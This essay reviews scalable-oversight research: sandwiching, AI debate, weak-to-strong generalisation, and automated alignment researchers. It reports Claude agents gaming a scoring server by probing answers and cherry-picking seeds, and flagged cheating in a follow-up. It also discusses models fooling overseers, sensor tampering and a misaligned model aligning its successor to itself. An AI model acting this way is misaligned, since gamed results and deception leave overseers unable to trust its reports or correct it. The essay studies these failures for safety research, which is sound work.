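Cotra hoped for better methods than plain chat or feedback. After she argued in a 2022 post that a naive safety effort would probably end in an AI takeover, a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about her earlier proposal. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching", and that the new post had considered naive strategies to contrast them with more promising ones. She thought carefully built versions of debate, amplification (roughly, splitting a hard question among many helpers) and recursive reward modelling (using models to help people judge other models) could make a significant difference, and that sandwiching could test them. She cited no results, and the methods still needed testing.

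In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for holes. Early studies found that this didn't help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story, and found no benefit from adding arguments for both answers. A follow-up by much the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes. Its 16 judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and selected quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. But in *Debating with More Persuasive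 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time, against 60% for judges with no help. Humans wrote the arguments in the earlier studies and GPT-4-Turbo wrote them in this one, but the bigger difference is probably what the judges could see. Parrish's judges had the story and the best quotations even without the arguments, so the arguments could add little, whereas Khan's judges never saw the story and got all their evidence from the debaters.

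Access to quotations can't explain everything, because Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and can also use quotations. Judges scored 78% with consultancy. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and with no opponent to correct it, judges often believed it.

Debate tests both whether a model can help the judge and whether the judge can avoid being fooled, because one debater always argues for a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had each model write 16 versions of an argument and used the most persuasive. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The debate result is encouraging for Yudkowsky's question, because searching harder for convincing arguments helped judges reach the right answer. However, it depended on a tool that marked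 which quotations really came from the story. Khan and colleagues write that without it, the dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

### When the judge has already seen the answer

The models in all these experiments are now several generations old. A more lasting problem is that the experimental consultant is wrong half the time, more often than anyone would expect of a good model. People who know that a model is usually right have a strong reason to accept its answers, and an oversight method has to do better than simply accepting them.

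Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with people who knew the model was usually but not always right. They used two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept them.

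Half of the participants first read arguments for both options. This didn't significantly raise their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. When people corrected the model, they often did so by catching it in a contradiction, which wouldn't work on a model that lied consistently.

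The second study gave people much better conditions. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then had about 20 minutes per question to research it online. One group also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. That group scored 73%, against 74% for the group without the list and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people is a small sample, but the AI doesn't seem to have helped much.

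After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even where it was wrong. Whenever they found support for one of its claims, they seem to have trusted its conclusion more. The experiment tested whether people could resist being misled as well as whether they could get useful help. It was a mild test of resistance because, as far as anyone knows, GPT-4's mistakes weren't deliberate, but participants still couldn't reliably catch them.

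The same researchers also re-examined the data from Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people relying on their own knowledge when they had it and trusting the assistant for the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming less common. It wouldn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where people could check quotations against the story.

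Debate may work better than consultancy when judges start out with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. This doesn't show that debate beats simply accepting the answers of a model that is usually right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten that approach with human judges and a modern frontier model.

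### Simulated users

One recent attempt at sandwiching mostly does without people. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to help non-experts tell an AI what website to build. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates the tree after each set of answers and, at the end, writes a professional requirements document.

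The researchers started from 37 real websites and had models write up what each site's owner might have wanted. They scored each new document by the share of those wishes it met. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, the method scored 0.67, ordinary conversation scored 0.50, and a coding tool that asked no questions scored 0.48. The gain over conversation was 54% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

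In these main results, the "non-expert" was DeepSeek-R1, which was given the list of wishes and played a user, and the "expert" was another model that scored the documents. The only human user was a hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but there was no comparison group.

The study tests whether users can be helped to express what they want, and hardly tests whether they can be fooled. Nobody tried to persuade the user to accept a bad website, and a user who already has the list of wishes is hard to mislead about them. The researchers had also tried Claude and GPT-5 as users, but neither played a non-expert well enough to say "don't know" or "don't care". DeepSeek-R1 did better, matching people's choices 68% of the time, while two people matched each other 72% of the time. That is good agreement about which options to pick,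 but it is little evidence of whether the model would fall for the same bad arguments as a person.

Some evidence suggests it might not. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding. In one of its comparisons, AI judges that started with false beliefs were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. With some other models, debate did correct such judges.

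## Whether a method that works in a test will work on stronger models

Cotra expected methods that succeed in sandwiching to have a good chance of working on models that outperform every expert. In an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she wrote that researchers would first need to keep the experts' knowledge out of the process and find that similar tools worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If they did, she saw no particular reason for the tools to fail when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is plausible, since nothing special happens inside a model when it overtakes the last expert, but the argument only covers models slightly better than the best humans.

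### What might have to stay the same

Yudkowsky wrote that this kind of thought needs careful hedging "on pain of undignified planetary extinction". He named three things that might be true during an experiment and false later:

- **The model can't yet model human psychology in detail.** People might supervise a model well because it doesn't understand them well enough to exploit their blind spots.
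- **Training applies little optimization power.** In other words, the search for a high score doesn't push very hard. The summarisation team had already seen summaries get worse when it pushed harder.
- **The environment is the same in training and in use.** A very capable AI changes the world by acting in it. For example, a stock-picking model might learn from a market that ignores its small trades, then manage so much money that every other trader reacts to it.

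Yudkowsky's proposed test of whether a system fools people has similar limits. He thought it could work if researchers didn't try too many times, the system wasn't too capable, and the system didn't anticipate the people checking it. Researchers learn from each failed attempt what the checkers catch, so a method that passes after a hundred attempts may just be the one whose errors the checkers miss.

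He did not think such experiments were useless, but he objected to researchers believing they had solved alignment if they had not listed five "stability conditions" that held in the experiment and might be necessary for the method to work. He gave three examples, followed by "and so on and so on".

The condition about psychology also suggests what kind of AI to build. Yudkowsky said he would want one that was superhuman at engineering and worse than humans at modelling and manipulating people, if that was possible at all. Cotra agreed in a footnote that this could be really good, because people might use such a system to reduce the risk from other AI projects without first learning to supervise every kind of superhuman model. Language models are an awkward starting point for this, since they learn by predicting what people write.

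Cotra and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how networks generalise. Cotra had described theoretical alignment work as assuming roughly the worst case, in which a network always generalises in whichever way is worst for humans while still fitting its training data. Yudkowsky thought this described "humanity's entire experience with ML to date", unless generalising only meant getting one more example of the same kind right. Cotra replied that many researchers saw plenty of human-like generalisation in neural networks. She hadn't found their arguments very compelling, but was unsure either way.

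### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study this without human supervisors. Collin Burns had earlier led the work on contrast-consistent search, and the new team, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
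2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers 80%. Then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

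Training rewards a student model for copying its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever do better than the teacher. The hope is that a large model has already learned the task in pretraining, and that the labels mainly show it which task people want it to do. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

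| Task | PGR from simply training on the weak labels | PGR with the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the student was only a little larger | Higher, especially for larger students |
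| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1 | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 |

The figure of nearly 0.8 came from adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. The weak result on ChatGPT replies is the most worrying for alignment, because RLHF relies on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

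Still, students nearly always beat their teachers, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's remark about generalisation.

Burns and colleagues also listed ways their setup differs from the real problem. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels might learn to reproduce human judgement. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small models. This difference is close to Yudkowsky's condition about psychology, and it could make the finding about copied mistakes misleading.

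They also worried that GPT-4's training text already included people answering similar questions, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text and may be harder to bring out. As a first check, they used AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, to supervise DINO, a newer one pretrained without labels. DINO still did much better than AlexNet.

They left optimization power as an open question. They measured how well their models predicted people's preferences, but never trained an assistant to score highly on those predictions. Even without that training, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, because it was learning the teacher's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and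 Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

The number of attempts is also a concern. Burns and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that they checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process. They made a fair attempt at the list Yudkowsky wanted, but it left out the environment. The teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data all came from the same distribution.

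### A teacher on unfamiliar ground

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested weak-to-strong training on data unlike what the teacher had learned from. With AlexNet as teacher and DINO as student, plain weak-to-strong training closes about 60% of the gap on ordinary photographs. But when a teacher that had learned from ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, the student ended up less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

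The researchers also tested less artificial changes: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. These lowered PGR nearly as much, to an average of about 0.02. Using several teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one raised the average to 0.16 with three teachers and 0.19 with more, which still left more than 80% of the gap. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, although the researchers had not labelled which one was best.

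Plain training on weak labels worked better on text, with a positive PGR in all of their text classification tests, though some of the gaps between teacher and ceiling were tiny. In one medical test, the teacher scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%, so one percentage point of accuracy was more than half the gap.

Jeon and colleagues compare the teacher to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. The student is trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the data is unfamiliar only to the teacher. Yudkowsky's condition is harder to meet, because he was thinking of an AI whose actions change the environment after training. The study doesn't test that, but if blurring some photographs can make a student worse than its teacher, it would be rash to assume that a method would still work after the bigger change.

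### Nine Claude agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a contest at Anthropic in which people and Claude competed to raise PGR. (Jiaxin Wen had also led the experiment on misleading human judges and the work on unsupervised elicitation.) The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two chat replies, using labels from a half-billion-parameter model.

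Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and shared its findings and code with the others. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

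The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but not change the method. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They report that this method had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78, so its failure is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, instead presents the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues suspect they brought out Sonnet 4's own preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B. They also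 say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's internal states that might track which reply was better. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method used the end that agreed more often with the weak teacher. It then gave more weight in training to labels on which this probe and the teacher agreed. This is a little closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than training the student without looking at its internal states. But a high score doesn't show that anyone understands what the direction represents, and the method went on to adjust the student in other ways.

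The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat. The agents could not see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others worked out correct answers by changing the prediction on one example and checking whether the score rose. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

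The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still gamed the test.

The small student is unlikely to understand its supervisors too well, so in that respect the experiment is as safe as Yudkowsky could ask. But the agents were capable, made an enormous number of attempts, and knew that a server was checking their work. Yudkowsky said these three things would spoil his test, and the agents did find ways to fool the checker. The researchers noticed because they had the correct answers and could inspect the agents' work. The successful transfer to maths and code is therefore better evidence for the best method than the 0.97 is.

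A follow-up in August 2026 had much better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, a monitor read their code, and the operating system blocked their access to one benchmark for each problem. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs and did not include any of those methods in their reported results.

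They also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the sort of small step Cotra had in mind, and it went well, although Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%.

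Chen and colleagues come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's demand. They say their results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also say they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and that the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure.

### When nobody can check

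One of Cotra's ideas for judging a model that beats every human was to give experts and non-experts the same AI help, have each group train a stock-picking model, and compare the models. If the help is good enough, the experts' knowledge should no longer matter and the models should behave alike. Agreement would be reassuring, but the models could also agree because the help led both groups into the same mistake.

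Another idea was to wait a year and see which stocks went up. Cotra liked this as a check on research but thought it scary to rely on outcomes alone for training, because a strongly superhuman AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger, by then working at Anthropic, described current models as pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether anything is wrong, researchers have ground truth, so they can fix a problem and check again. They lose this with a system smarter than its overseers, because it may do things too complex for them to understand. Hubinger thought this had not really happened yet, because people could still understand what the models were doing, even though some records were long.

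So success with today's models is weak evidence about the case Hubinger fears. Part of his answer is "one-shotting alignment", his term for designing a training process that people can trust even when they can't reliably evaluate the result. He expects the best evidence for such a process to come from first testing it on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they know how to detect. This still relies on a form of Cotra's assumption, because the process has to work on the real model as it did on the deliberately misaligned ones.

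In 2021, Yudkowsky had dismissed the related hope that a single clean algorithm could align models at every scale. Cotra wasn't sure whether this was possible, and he replied, "It's not possible. Not for us, anyways." He pointed out that researchers took decades to replace the sigmoid, a function that neural networks used to rely on, with the simpler ReLU. He expected the first powerful AI systems to arrive before alignment researchers had found their equivalent of ReLU. One reader objected that an idea that takes decades on average can turn up early by luck, and put the chance of this at perhaps 10 to 20% if only years remain. Another thought that a clean solution would need several such ideas, which makes luck less likely to be enough.

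A commenter on Hubinger's post thought that people could avoid the big leap by using an aligned model to help align a slightly smarter one, which could help align the next, and so on. The commenter claimed that "the sandwiching paper" had tested this step and that it "worked wonderfully". If the commenter meant the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the claim is greatly overstated, because they didn't align any model. The commenter later conceded that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models or use pairs of weaker ones.

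Burns and colleagues had tried something like this with weaker models, training a chain in which each model labelled data for the next larger one. On chess, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. On language tasks it helped only a little, and on predicting preferences for ChatGPT's replies it didn't help at all. Smaller steps seem to help when the problem is a large gap between models, but they don't solve the problem in general.

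Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working. But he thought capabilities were growing exponentially, so each step would be bigger than the last. Another commenter answered that this depends on how capabilities are measured, since the same progress looks steady on some benchmark-based scales. Neither view settles how much harder oversight gets with each step. Hubinger also worried that a misaligned model that helps build its successor could align the successor to itself and leave any takeover attempt to later models. This second worry doesn't depend on how capabilities are measured.

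Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no model is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about the final judgement that the next model is safe to use. People can't measure this directly, because they can't put a possibly dangerous AI in a position to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and decide how much the results mean, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong.

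If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Yudkowsky's question about fooling people with health advice therefore applies to safety reports too. Combining evidence from several tests is also hard, because the tests may share blind spots. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if they fail independently, but 10% if they all have the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this worse, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make similar mistakes.

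Their paper offers an argument, not an experiment, and human researchers share blind spots too. In most sciences people eventually correct such errors, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. With a sufficiently dangerous AI, the first sign of a mistake might be a catastrophe. The remaining options are to improve human supervision until people can judge this kind of work, or to train AI researchers on tasks people can check and predict how they will do on the others.
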